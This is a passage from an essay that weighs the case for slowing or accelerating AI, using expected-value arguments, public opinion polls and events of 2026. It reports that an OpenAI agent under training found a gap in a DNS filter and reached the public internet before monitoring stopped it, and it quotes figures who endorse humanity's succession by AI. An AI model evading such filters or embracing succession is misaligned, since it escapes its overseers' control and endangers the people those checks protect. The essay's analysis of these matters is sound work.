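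If humans survive the arrival of AI but then have a 1% chance each year of losing control, they would keep it for about a century on average, and Barnett would be right that safety work secures very little of the cosmic future. But if there is also a 1% chance that human control becomes permanent, the expected number of future lives is still 1% of 10²³, or 10²¹. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney (2019) used simple models of this kind of uncertainty to test whether the far future still dominates when the effects of present actions are so hard to predict.

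Denkenberger has the stronger arithmetic, but his argument depends on a small chance of an enormous benefit, and nobody has good evidence about the size of that chance. Someone who distrusts such reasoning can reasonably set the far future aside. Hendrycks and colleagues use the same kind of reasoning when they answer accelerationists who say that humanity loses a galaxy for each year of delay. They reply that if humanity goes extinct, "we could lose the cosmos", though Barnett would ask who "we" refers to.

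### Counting only the living

Without the far future, how much safety does a delay have to buy?

About 170,000 people die every day (Bostrom 2026, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*). That is 62 million a year, or about 620 million in a decade, so Barnett's "nearly a billion" looks too high. On the generous assumption that advanced AI would prevent all these deaths, a year's delay would mean 62 million more deaths, or 0.8% of the people alive. Counting only people alive now, the delay is worth it if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points. On Bostrom's 2003 reasoning, a cut of one ten-millionth of a percentage point would have been enough.

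So Barnett is right that whether delay is worthwhile depends on facts about AI and safety research, but delay wouldn't have to reduce the risk by much. If the risk is 10%, a year's delay would be worthwhile if safety work in that year removed a tenth of that risk. Barnett disagrees with the cautious mainly because he thinks the risk is very low and that delay would hardly reduce it. One reader also complained that he treats the long-run harms as unknowable while taking the cures almost for granted.

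Bostrom's new paper goes further, comparing humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. Without superintelligence, he assumes, people have about 40 years left on average. With it, medicine might keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would give them around 1,400 years. If the chance that AI kills everyone is *x*, launching superintelligence raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which holds for any *x* below about 97%.

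The 97% figure comes almost entirely from the assumed 1,400 years of life. If superintelligence added only twenty years to people's lives, the same calculation would allow a risk of 33%. The calculation also compares launching now with never launching, although most people who want caution would accept waiting. When Bostrom lets the launch date vary, the best delay is often a few years or less. He favours moving quickly until a system is nearly ready and then pausing for some months or a few years, because researchers can learn most from testing the actual system.

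Even these delays may be too short, because Bostrom's basic timing model overstates the risk of dying during a short wait. In the model, everybody has the same chance of dying each year before superintelligence arrives. For people to have 40 years left on average, that chance must be 2.5% a year. The actual death rate is about a third of that, because most people die late in life.

The mathematician Olle Häggström was appalled by Bostrom's paper. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that it leaves out future generations, including what living people want for them. He also complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent, and thinks that building superintelligence should require the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population. The patient in Bostrom's comparison can refuse the operation, but nobody could opt out if a company launched superintelligence. In the discussion under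 the LessWrong version, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom says he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, and only wanted to see what it implies.

Häggström has the stronger argument. People who are already dying could reply that nobody asked them to consent to a delay either, and they deserve an answer, but letting an illness run its course while people decide is different from risking the lives of healthy people who said no. Hendrycks and colleagues, at the other extreme, are less convincing. They want the risk of extinction reduced to something like 0.001% per century before AI advances quickly. They don't say how long that would take, and if it took two hundred years, everyone alive today would be dead.

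### Arriving is one thing, turning out badly another

One can accept all of this and still believe that advanced AI is coming. Writers on acceleration often slide from the claim that it will arrive to the separate claim that its outcome is already fixed.

In the Foundation for American Innovation's *Where Is This All Heading?* (2024), Samuel Hammond explains that he takes the risk of extinction seriously because of his sympathy with e/acc. The founders of e/acc argue that physics favours systems that capture and use more energy, and that this pulls any advanced civilisation towards superhuman AI. Hammond finds much of this plausible, but he says that even if it is true, nothing in thermodynamics guarantees that the result will be good for people. In his example, AIs could rearrange the solar system into a vast, intricate crystal that nobody would have any reason to want.

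Hammond compares the arrival of AI to a phase transition, like water freezing. The change may be inevitable once conditions are right, but the form it takes isn't. Iron is an even clearer example than water. When it cools below about 770°C, its atoms line up with their neighbours, and a weak magnet nearby can influence which way they point. The same magnet has much less effect once the iron is cold. If AI is like this, a modest early effort could matter a lot.

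The magnet comparison doesn't show that anyone knows where to intervene. Hammond expects the side effects of millions of people adopting AI to matter more than any single machine, and says past changes of this kind produced societies nobody had intended. He thinks people acting together still have some hope of influencing the direction of change, but admits nobody knows for sure how.

Even a small chance of success can be worth a lot, though. Suppose advanced AI is certain to arrive and carries a 10% risk of extinction, and a research programme or treaty has a 2% chance of halving that risk. On average, it reduces the risk by 2% of five percentage points, or 0.1 points. Among eight billion people, that is eight million expected lives saved, not counting people not yet born. This figure is an average over all possible outcomes, and the programme or treaty will most likely save nobody.

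| What the effort might do to a 10% risk | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|
| 2% chance of halving it | 8 million |
| One-in-a-million chance of halving it | 400 |
| 2% chance of halving it, 1% chance of doubling it | 0 |
| Nothing, because the outcome is fixed | 0 |

The calculation already assumes that AI will arrive, so accepting acceleration doesn't weaken the case for reducing the risk. The case disappears only in the last row, where nobody can affect the outcome. A person would have to be extremely sure of the strongest version of the control claim to rely on that row, because even a one-in-a-million chance is worth 400 lives.

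The third row is a more serious problem. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. If it comes too early and nothing happens, people may refuse to pause later, when it would help. A pause could also push the work into secret military projects, or let faster chips pile up, so that progress is more sudden when it resumes. Nobody knows whether a given effort has a 2% chance of helping or a 1% chance of doing harm. This uncertainty is a good reason to choose carefully between efforts, but it doesn't support Tivy's advice to leave the destiny of the species to the divine.

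### What the stops of 2026 showed

People tried to slow or direct AI in several ways in 2026, so the claim about control can now be judged partly on evidence.

On 20 September, an AI agent that OpenAI was training got onto the internet. It was supposed to search an offline copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filter for DNS, the system that turns web names into addresses, and reached a public chatbot through that gap. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its safety case had assumed the model couldn't do this. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models and any use of those models with tools.

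The monitoring triggered an automatic alarm within 15 minutes, which reached human reviewers three minutes later, according to the Chinese newspaper report *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (北京商报, 2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October after 11 days. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, says that its frontier training now runs without live internet access and that it can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

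This was OpenAI's second halt in three months. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes rules that the company announced in August, after the earlier halt. If the monitoring system raises an alert and staff can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they have to pause the run.

So at least one leading company can stop, and did so when stopping was expensive, which is hard to reconcile with Land's view that people can only cooperate with the process. In his cybernetic terms, OpenAI built a thermostat. But a thermostat keeps the heating working, and OpenAI paused to fix a fault and carry on. ChatGPT stayed online throughout, and nothing obliged rival companies to wait. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) had said in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some work, but that "neither is stopping."

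The episode also weakens one of Barnett's arguments. He wrote in January that current models seemed genuinely ethical and that he saw no empirical basis for suspecting otherwise. By August, according to Axios, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was saying that the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". The agent wasn't plotting against anyone when it slipped past a filter to finish a search, but it did something its developers had tried to prevent and had already penalised in training.

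The White House accord on "Super Intelligence", the administration's name for AI in general, comes closer to steering the whole industry. Companies signed it with President Trump on 29 September. In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, Reuters reported on 3 December that six of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Competitors can evidently accept the same obligation at the same time, as the two racing companies in Tivy's case needed to do. But the commitments are voluntary, and hiring an auditor is much cheaper than slowing down. The accord will be better evidence that the industry can be steered if an auditor objects to a profitable model and the company holds it back.

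Some politicians want to go much further. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Reason's article *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI, pause advanced development and create a federal department for AI. The bill shows that elected politicians can put refusal on the agenda, but any member of Congress can introduce a bill, so it is weak evidence about whether a country would refuse. Congress hasn't passed it in the three months since, but that is also weak evidence, because major laws often take years. Even if it passed, it would bind only one country.

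A ban may be hard to enforce everywhere. Hendrycks and colleagues thought in 2023 that governments could track the specialised chips that AI needs, much as they track uranium, without spying on everybody. Bostrom and Buterin both worry that tracking chips might stop working during a long pause, because dangerous models may eventually run on ordinary computers.

These events show that people can interrupt the process and probably shape parts of it, but not that they can stop it for good. The arguments of Buterin, Leo and Hammond depend only on the first point and don't require a permanent stop. A writer who claims that nobody can steer anything needs to account for these events.

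### Pressman's two buttons

John David Pressman, who writes about language models, thinks a long pause in AI development would be more dangerous than continuing. He accepts much of Land's account of what is happening, but not of what ought to happen. In *Varieties of Doom* (2025), he refuses to give a single probability of doom because "doom" covers at least seven outcomes. In the mildest, people feel useless beside machines that do everything better. In others, a new species of intelligent machines kills humanity and flourishes, or mindless machines turn the universe into paperclips. In the worst, machines torture people.

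These differences affect Pressman's choice between two hypothetical buttons. The first pauses AI for 30 years, which he thinks carries a 15% chance of a nuclear war that kills 95% of people and permanently ends industrial civilisation. The second goes ahead with AI and carries a 10% chance that machines kill everyone, then build a civilisation 70% as valuable as the one we would have built. He would press the second, but says he would choose the first if the machines were paperclip maximisers.

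On his figures, the second button is better for people alive now, who face a 10% chance of being killed instead of about 14%. It also preserves more of the future's value, 97% on average instead of 85%. Even if the machines that replace us are worthless, it still preserves 90%, so by his own numbers he should press it regardless of the quality of our successors, which he discusses at length.

Pressman counts the risk of nuclear war only against a pause. A rush to superintelligence could also start a war, if rivals attacked to stop someone else from finishing first. So although he may be right that a pause has serious risks, he hasn't shown that they are larger than the risks of rushing.

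His estimate for the paperclip machine is also too confident. He separately estimates the chance that machines will have each of six good qualities, such as consciousness and getting bored with repetition. He then multiplies the chances that each is missing and gets about a four in ten million chance that all six are. Multiplying assumes that the failures are independent, but one bad design could easily cause all six. The chance of all six failing could then be as high as 1%, or 25,000 times greater, without changing any of his individual estimates. He does warn readers not to take the numbers literally.

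Pressman shows that someone can accept acceleration and still think hard about how it could go wrong. He only partly fits the positions discussed so far, though, because he is still a transhumanist. He hopes humanity will transcend its present condition soon, before its values get worse.

### A belief that makes the work easier

Some people who expect machines to replace humanity see no problem with this. Hendrycks and colleagues quote the AI scientist Richard Sutton as saying that "succession to AI is inevitable" and that "we should not resist succession". They also report that Google's co-founder Larry Page called it "speciesist" for humans to keep control of AIs.

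In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), the AI researcher Jan Kulveit offers an explanation for why such views spread. People who build AI usually want to think of themselves as good people doing exciting work, and this is painful to reconcile with a belief that the work might end in human extinction. They could quit, but that is hard. They could also come across the idea that AIs are humanity's children, that humans were never so wonderful, or that nobody could have prevented the outcome anyway. These ideas relieve the discomfort, so people remember them and pass them on, and successionism can spread without anyone cynically inventing it.

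Kulveit gives people who find successionism attractive a reason to recheck their arguments, especially if their salaries depend on it. But he doesn't show that successionism is false, just as Bratton's stages of grief didn't show that his opponents were wrong. Beliefs about doom could also spread because they are dramatic and make the believer feel important.

His explanation also applies to some of the milder positions. "Nobody is steering" would comfort an engineer at an AI company almost as well as "the machines deserve to win", since both imply that the result isn't her fault. Garton's "Let go" could do the same, as could the acceptance that Bratton distrusts. Tivy noticed this in his "doomer accelerationist", who expects the work to kill everyone and carries on. Yet his own advice to leave human destiny to the divine would let that employee continue the work with a clearer conscience.

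The explanation fits less well where a position asks its holder to give something up. Gupta wants people to stop buying things made with cruelty, Leo asks companies to give up advantages, and Buterin wants a way to shut down most of the world's AI computing, including computing his friends use. These positions may be mistaken, but nobody would adopt them for comfort. The explanation also fits the translator badly, because she isn't building AI and has no guilt to relieve. Learning to live with what has happened to her trade would not mean making excuses for anyone.

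### Living with the expectation of catastrophe

People who think extinction is likely also have to find a way to live, and some of their answers resemble those of the writers they criticise.

The "death with dignity" strategy that Tivy cited came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who announced it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on 1 April 2022. The date let readers take it as a joke, but he had plainly come to think that humanity would probably not survive. He proposed that people judge their work by how much it improved the odds of survival rather than by whether it would save the world. He measured dignity on a scale where doubling a very small chance of survival always counts the same, so going from one in a million to two in a million earns as much as going from one in a thousand to two in a thousand.

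Yudkowsky's idea of dignity solves a problem of motivation. People who care only about winning will give up or try something reckless when winning looks hopeless, and he wanted to discourage both. Like Gary Snyder's remark that saving nature is a matter of character, the idea gives people a reason to act even when they will probably fail. But Snyder's reason covers anything a decent person might do, while Yudkowsky's dignity comes only from improving the odds of survival, so a nurse who sits with a dying patient earns none. As a whole philosophy of life, it would make the present matter only for its effect on the catastrophe.

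Jeffrey Ladish replied in the essay *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022). In card games, an "out" is a card that could still win a losing game. A good player who is behind works out which cards would save her and plays as if one of them were coming. Ladish thought this would motivate people better than talk of dying, because it keeps them trying to win. His approach and Yudkowsky's recommend much the same work. But people who follow Ladish's advice may choose the out they like best instead of the most likely one, and Yudkowsky had already warned against planning as if a comfortable assumption were true.

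Later that year, a writer who goes by Valentine published *Here's the exit* on LessWrong. He suggested to readers who were frantic about AI that thinking constantly about the end of the world can be a way to avoid older, more personal pain. He argued that the body's alarm system exists for dangers that people must deal with in minutes, and that AI isn't one. He advised them to calm down by paying attention to their bodies and to what they were avoiding, and only then to decide what to do.

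A person who had an unhappy childhood can still be right about AI. Valentine was also diagnosing people he had mostly never met, some of whom were worried because they had found an argument convincing. Some people who take the exit may never come back to the problem.

His practical advice is still sound, and it doesn't depend on the diagnosis. Panicking doesn't help surgeons operate on a patient they think may die, and exhausted researchers are unlikely to find what others have missed. Staying calm also doesn't require acceptance. Someone can sleep well, work on AI safety and take her children swimming without believing that the outcome is fixed or that the swimming matters only if everyone survives. If she thinks the risk of extinction is 10%, she also thinks her children will most likely grow up and need to know how to swim.

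## How public debate receives these attitudes

Many people probably worry about AI and carry on with ordinary life, but nobody knows how many. No published survey seems to measure the post-accelerationist stance. Pollsters would have to ask the same people whether technological change is self-reinforcing, whether anyone can steer it, whether it will end in catastrophe or transcendence, and what they plan to do in the meantime. The polls from 2025 and 2026 cover these questions separately, mostly in the United States.

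### Expecting it without wanting it

The most useful survey on whether people see advanced AI as inevitable was commissioned by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superhuman AI under present conditions. The poll of 2,000 US adults ran from 29 September to 5 October 2025. According to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), 75% think somebody will develop "expert-level" AI, meaning systems that work on their own and match skilled professionals at a wide range of tasks, and 67% think somebody will develop superhuman AI.

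Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% of American adults think superhuman AI should wait until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, or should never be built. It also finds that 73% support "slow, heavily regulated" development, while only 5% want development as quickly as possible. Since 67% expect superhuman AI and 64% oppose it on present terms, at least 31% (67 + 64 − 100), most of whom have presumably not read any Land, accept the forecast but reject the endorsement claim.

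The pollsters first told people that several companies were trying to build these systems, which may have raised the share who expect them. "It will be developed" is also a weaker claim than "nobody can stop it", because a respondent might think politicians could prevent superhuman AI but won't. Expecting it doesn't seem to make people like it, though. The respondents who knew most about current AI were the most likely to expect expert-level systems (86%) and to oppose building them on present terms (71%).

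An Ipsos poll from March 2026, which the campaign group Public Citizen cites, comes closer to measuring the whole attitude. In it, 66% of Americans agreed that AI development needs to slow down, and 76% felt that people need to keep up with it, so at least 42% must have agreed with both. A person can consistently hold both views, wanting slower development while still feeling the need to keep up with its current pace.

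The wish for a slower pace has held steady. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% of respondents in a February survey said "too quickly" and 2% said "too slowly". *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports nearly the same figure, 64%, from a late-September poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. The share was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans. According to the headline of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

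### The middle answer

Many polls offer a middle answer. Pew Research Center (2026) asks whether the growing use of AI makes people more excited or more concerned. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,320 adults in June and July what AI will do to the country over the next ten years (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

| Survey | Wary | In the middle | Keen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | 52% more concerned | 37% equally concerned and excited | 9% more excited |
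| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 39% negative | 35% equally positive and negative | 18% positive |
| Labow, September 2026 | 64% too quickly | about 25% at the right pace | 8% too slowly |
| Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025, on expert-level AI | 57% against on present terms | 22% "ambiguous" | 17% in favour |

In December 2022, a couple of weeks after ChatGPT appeared, 46% of respondents to a Pew survey said they were equally concerned and excited about AI, making this the most common answer. By August 2023 that share had fallen to 36%, while the share who were mainly concerned rose from 38% to 52%. Neither figure has moved more than two points since, though AI has changed a great deal.

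People who answer "equally" may have thought hard about AI or not at all, but the Annenberg figures suggest that ignorance isn't the main reason for this answer. Heavy AI users gave it more often (37%) than people who hadn't used AI in the past month (22%), most of whom were negative.

Between 31 March and 2 April, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adults how they felt about AI and let them pick as many feelings as they liked from a list. The most common were "cautious" (54%) and "concerned" (47%), but 31% chose "curious" and 23% "hopeful", and people picked nearly three on average. Only 11% chose "indifferent". The list didn't include "resigned", so the poll doesn't measure how many people felt that way.

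The limited evidence of resignation is mostly anecdotal. In Change Research's *Americans Feel AI’s Impact and Worry About the Future*, a survey of 1,741 voters in February 2026, people complained that companies had forced AI on them and left them no way to opt out. Live Science's *'There's no shoving that genie back in the bottle'* describes a poll of 1,787 readers, 46% of whom wanted AI development to stop now. Most of those who left comments thought it was already too late, and one was glad to be old. These readers chose to take part, and people who comment on an article about the end of the world are not typical.

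YouGov's survey also raises doubt about whether the public shares the accelerationists' first premise. Respondents compared AI with professionals at various jobs, now and in ten years. For translating languages, 47% thought AI was already better, and 45% thought it would be better in ten years. For writing software, the share rose only from 34% to 37%. Anyone who believed the feedback claim should expect much larger gains. These answers are hard to reconcile with the 67% who expect superhuman AI, which suggests that responses depend on how much the pollsters explain first.

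The question closest to the stance came in another poll, which YouGov (2026) ran from 29 May to 1 June. In it, 61% of respondents agreed with a claim by Pope Leo, shown without his name, that we can embrace AI to relieve suffering as long as we keep our capacity for relationship and love. But 65% also agreed with the head of Google that AI will open up possibilities we can't yet imagine, and 54% with Sam Altman that it will change jobs as earlier technologies did. It is easy to agree with a pleasant statement, and YouGov didn't ask what anyone would give up for it.

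Evidence from other countries is more limited on this point. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes a 2025 Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, in which 52% said AI products made them nervous. That result doesn't show whether they thought anyone could stop AI.

### Does extinction drown out everything else?

Critics of the apocalyptic framing often argue that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this claim on 10,800 people in three online experiments between February and June 2024. They reported the results in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025).

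Some participants read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read about present problems such as bias and misinformation, others read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone the same across groups. In the first experiment, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second, they rated how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter, and in the third they rated all three.

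The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They didn't make people think it was less capable of causing present harms, and in the first experiment that rating also rose, by 0.18 points. People thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe regardless of what they had read.

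In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.051) after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. The third, larger experiment found no drop, so the second result may well have been due to chance.

A participant can rate both dangers nine out of ten, but legislators have limited time and must choose which to address. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) draws this distinction, accepting that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leaving open whether funding and regulators' attention are diverted. Critics also blame talk of extinction for the boom in AI investment. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, that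 ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then gave people more reason to worry.

Campaigners also complain that warnings about extinction don't get people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that these messages have failed to produce lasting public engagement, and that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. Their argument supports those who would rather discuss practical problems, such as how a translator will pay the rent. But Hoes and Gilardi didn't test headlines saying that AI will keep advancing and that people can still shape it. Such headlines might make readers steadier or make them stop paying attention.

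### Two camps, then three

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI labs to pause their largest training runs for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Some of the sharpest criticism came from researchers who also wanted to rein in the industry but thought the letter dwelt on speculative dangers and ignored the harm AI companies were already causing.

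That quarrel gave journalists two camps to write about. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, call the stereotypes of these camps "Ethics" and "Alignment". In the caricature, people in the Ethics camp care about bias, workers and power, dismiss excitement about AI as hype, and hold developers responsible for what they build. Those in the Alignment camp care about extinction, take the excitement seriously, and think geopolitics and competition partly determine the future, whatever individuals do.

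Bristow and colleagues object that the views of real people in the two camps overlap a good deal. Both camps distrust the companies and want regulation. They differ most over how likely an AI is to escape human control. People also disagree about many things that the division into two camps doesn't capture, including how much say anyone has over where technology goes.

That last disagreement is about the control claim. The two-camp picture ties this claim to the fear of extinction, so anyone who separates the two is hard to place. Tivy expects extinction, as the gloomier members of the Alignment camp do, but tells his readers to get on with something else. Hui worries about badly paid data workers, as the Ethics camp does, but thinks the machines really are something new.

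Bristow and colleagues warn that when a debate splits into us and them, it loses its "surprising validators", people who agree with the other side about something and so help their own side understand it. Buterin, for example, loves technology and wants a way to slow the world's AI chips, so programmers who would ignore a campaigner may listen to him.

*Humanity's Gambit*, an essay on an online forum, describes three narratives about AI, those of doomers, accelerationists and ethicists. It starts from *The AI Con*, a 2025 book by the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, which groups doomers and accelerationists together because both imagine AI as godlike. The essay argues that AI might become godlike, but also that other problems may get worse while everyone dreams about it. It proposes to "hold space" for all three narratives and to see AI as a gamble by a species in trouble.

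This moderation is rather empty. The author can't say whether the gamble is a good one and, in the comments, admits to being "an ignorant grain of sand". The word "gambit" also implies that a player chooses the move, but one commenter replied that companies race because each assumes a rival will build the technology anyway, so they never have to ask whether they should. The author's answer, that public opinion affects the labs, is better than the essay. Leo and Hui each reject something specific in all three narratives, which is more useful than accommodating them.

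People who break with a camp can be attacked for it. Matthew Barnett has written that a prominent effective altruist publicly called him a "sellout and traitor" because he had co-founded an AI company. He argued that the community had come to treat slowing AI down as a "sacred" cause, even though the case for it rests on many uncertain assumptions. This is his own account, and he favours acceleration, so he is hardly a moderate. Some readers of the same post thanked him for keeping such views in the discussion. It is fair to ask whether a founder believes what suits him, as Kulveit's account of comforting beliefs would suggest, but calling him a traitor accuses him of changing sides and doesn't address his arguments.

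### Whose inevitability?

Acceptance has political critics too. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that investigates automated decision-making, objected in September 2025 that talk of AI as inevitable repeats the industry's own claim. For example, a school board that believes every school will soon have an AI tutor might negotiate the price without asking whether the tutor helps children learn. Its purchase would then give the next board another reason to think there is no choice. Avriel Epps, a professor at the University of California, Riverside, likewise says in Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) that "nothing in the future is inevitable".

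That goes too far, because nobody can recall an open model that a million people have already downloaded. But AlgorithmWatch's objection is a good one against anyone who says only that AI is coming, as Bratton does in his stage of acceptance. It is weaker against Buterin or Leo, who say that some form of AI is here and then argue about which form.

Opposition to data centres, the buildings that house AI's computers, suggests that many people haven't accepted technological acceleration. Between February–March and June–July 2026, the share of Americans who told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that they would oppose a new data centre in their area rose from 49% to 61%. Their view of AI's overall effect on the country barely changed. Most respondents took part in both surveys, so a different sample can't explain the rise.

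Local opposition to data centres may also be getting results. Axios reports that developers cancelled a record number of them in the first quarter of 2026 amid local resistance, and quotes Morgan Stanley analysts who see public pushback "emerging as a binding constraint". A town that turns one away has made a decision about its own land and electricity, though it hasn't stopped AI, because the company may build in the next county. Even that local decision is more than we would expect if the strong version of the control claim were true.

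### A shared utopia and a spoiled word

The philosopher Émile Torres thinks accelerationists and longtermists (who give great weight to the far future) both want a posthuman civilisation spread across the stars, and disagree about whether to hurry or proceed carefully. With the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, longtermism and five related movements. If Torres is right, someone who stands halfway between the two sides has chosen only how fast to pursue that goal, without questioning it.

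Ozy Brennan replied in the magazine Asterisk that the acronym lumps together movements that disagree about much. Bristow and colleagues report a similar complaint, and also the argument that preventing a catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else the people preventing it believe.

Torres has a point about some of the writers who look moderate. Buterin's plan ends with uploaded minds, and Pressman hopes humanity will soon transcend its present condition. But the criticism doesn't apply to Leo, Gupta and Van Camp, who never wanted such a future at any pace. People can also fear extinction without wanting a cosmic utopia, for instance because they want their children to grow up.

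Many people who study terrorism now know the word "accelerationism" mainly as a way to destabilise society. The man who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch in March 2019 recommended it in that sense in his manifesto. A newspaper reader might therefore reasonably take "post-accelerationist" to mean a former extremist.

These writers have nothing to do with him, but pointing that out doesn't help with a reader who has already stopped reading. Fortunately, most of them don't need the word. Leo and Hui lose nothing by avoiding it, and Colquhoun, who was more committed to it, gave up on it in 2023.

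### Acceptance in the autumn of 2026

Professionals often call moderate acceptance "resilience". Between 26 December 2025 and 12 February 2026, the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University in North Carolina canvassed experts about how AI might affect people's ability to cope, and built its report around their written answers. Among respondents, 82% expected AI to play a much larger role within ten years, and 45% expected little or no resilience from the people living through the change. The sample wasn't random, so these figures describe only the experts who replied. Still, they show that someone can take the spread of AI for granted without being calm about it. Like the meditation app, an appeal to resilience can also leave the coping to the people the change hits hardest.

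Events in autumn 2026 made a calm attitude harder to maintain. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, though he judged current models low-risk. On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. The same day, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that even the heads of AI companies were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. President Trump opposed a slowdown because he feared it would give China an advantage.

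Forecast timelines also shortened. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, said in its November *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. It gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028. The researcher Ege Erdil was more cautious in a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published later that month. He put the chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, and gave 2040 as his median date for full automation.

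If the shorter forecasts are right, the feedback claim looks stronger and lawmakers have less time, so it is more realistic to accept that very capable AI is coming. But the AI Futures Project made its 2027 forecast on the condition that nobody deliberately slows development by much, so its forecasters apparently think somebody could. It is also odd for outsiders to insist that nobody can slow AI companies down when the heads of those companies ask governments to do so, though they may be asking because they expect governments to refuse.

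Ordinary voters have a better excuse for resignation, because they can want the government to control AI without trusting either party to do it. About eight in ten told AP-NORC pollsters that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government, but Labow notes that 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well.

A safety researcher at a leading lab has much less excuse for fatalism. Whether she should follow Bengio's advice to leave depends on what happens afterward. If the lab soon hires someone equally careful, her departure does little harm and warns the public. If it hires nobody, or someone who asks fewer questions, the next model may be more dangerous. She could reasonably stay or leave, but she can't reasonably conclude that her choice makes no difference because nobody controls AI development.

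The translator makes nobody less safe by accepting that machine translation has arrived, and the forecasts matter to her mostly for planning. A three-year degree in interpreting that began in January 2027 would finish at the end of 2029. She might then have ten years of work on Erdil's median, but none on the AI Futures Project's dates. A short course in hospital interpreting would be safer, since she could be working by summer.
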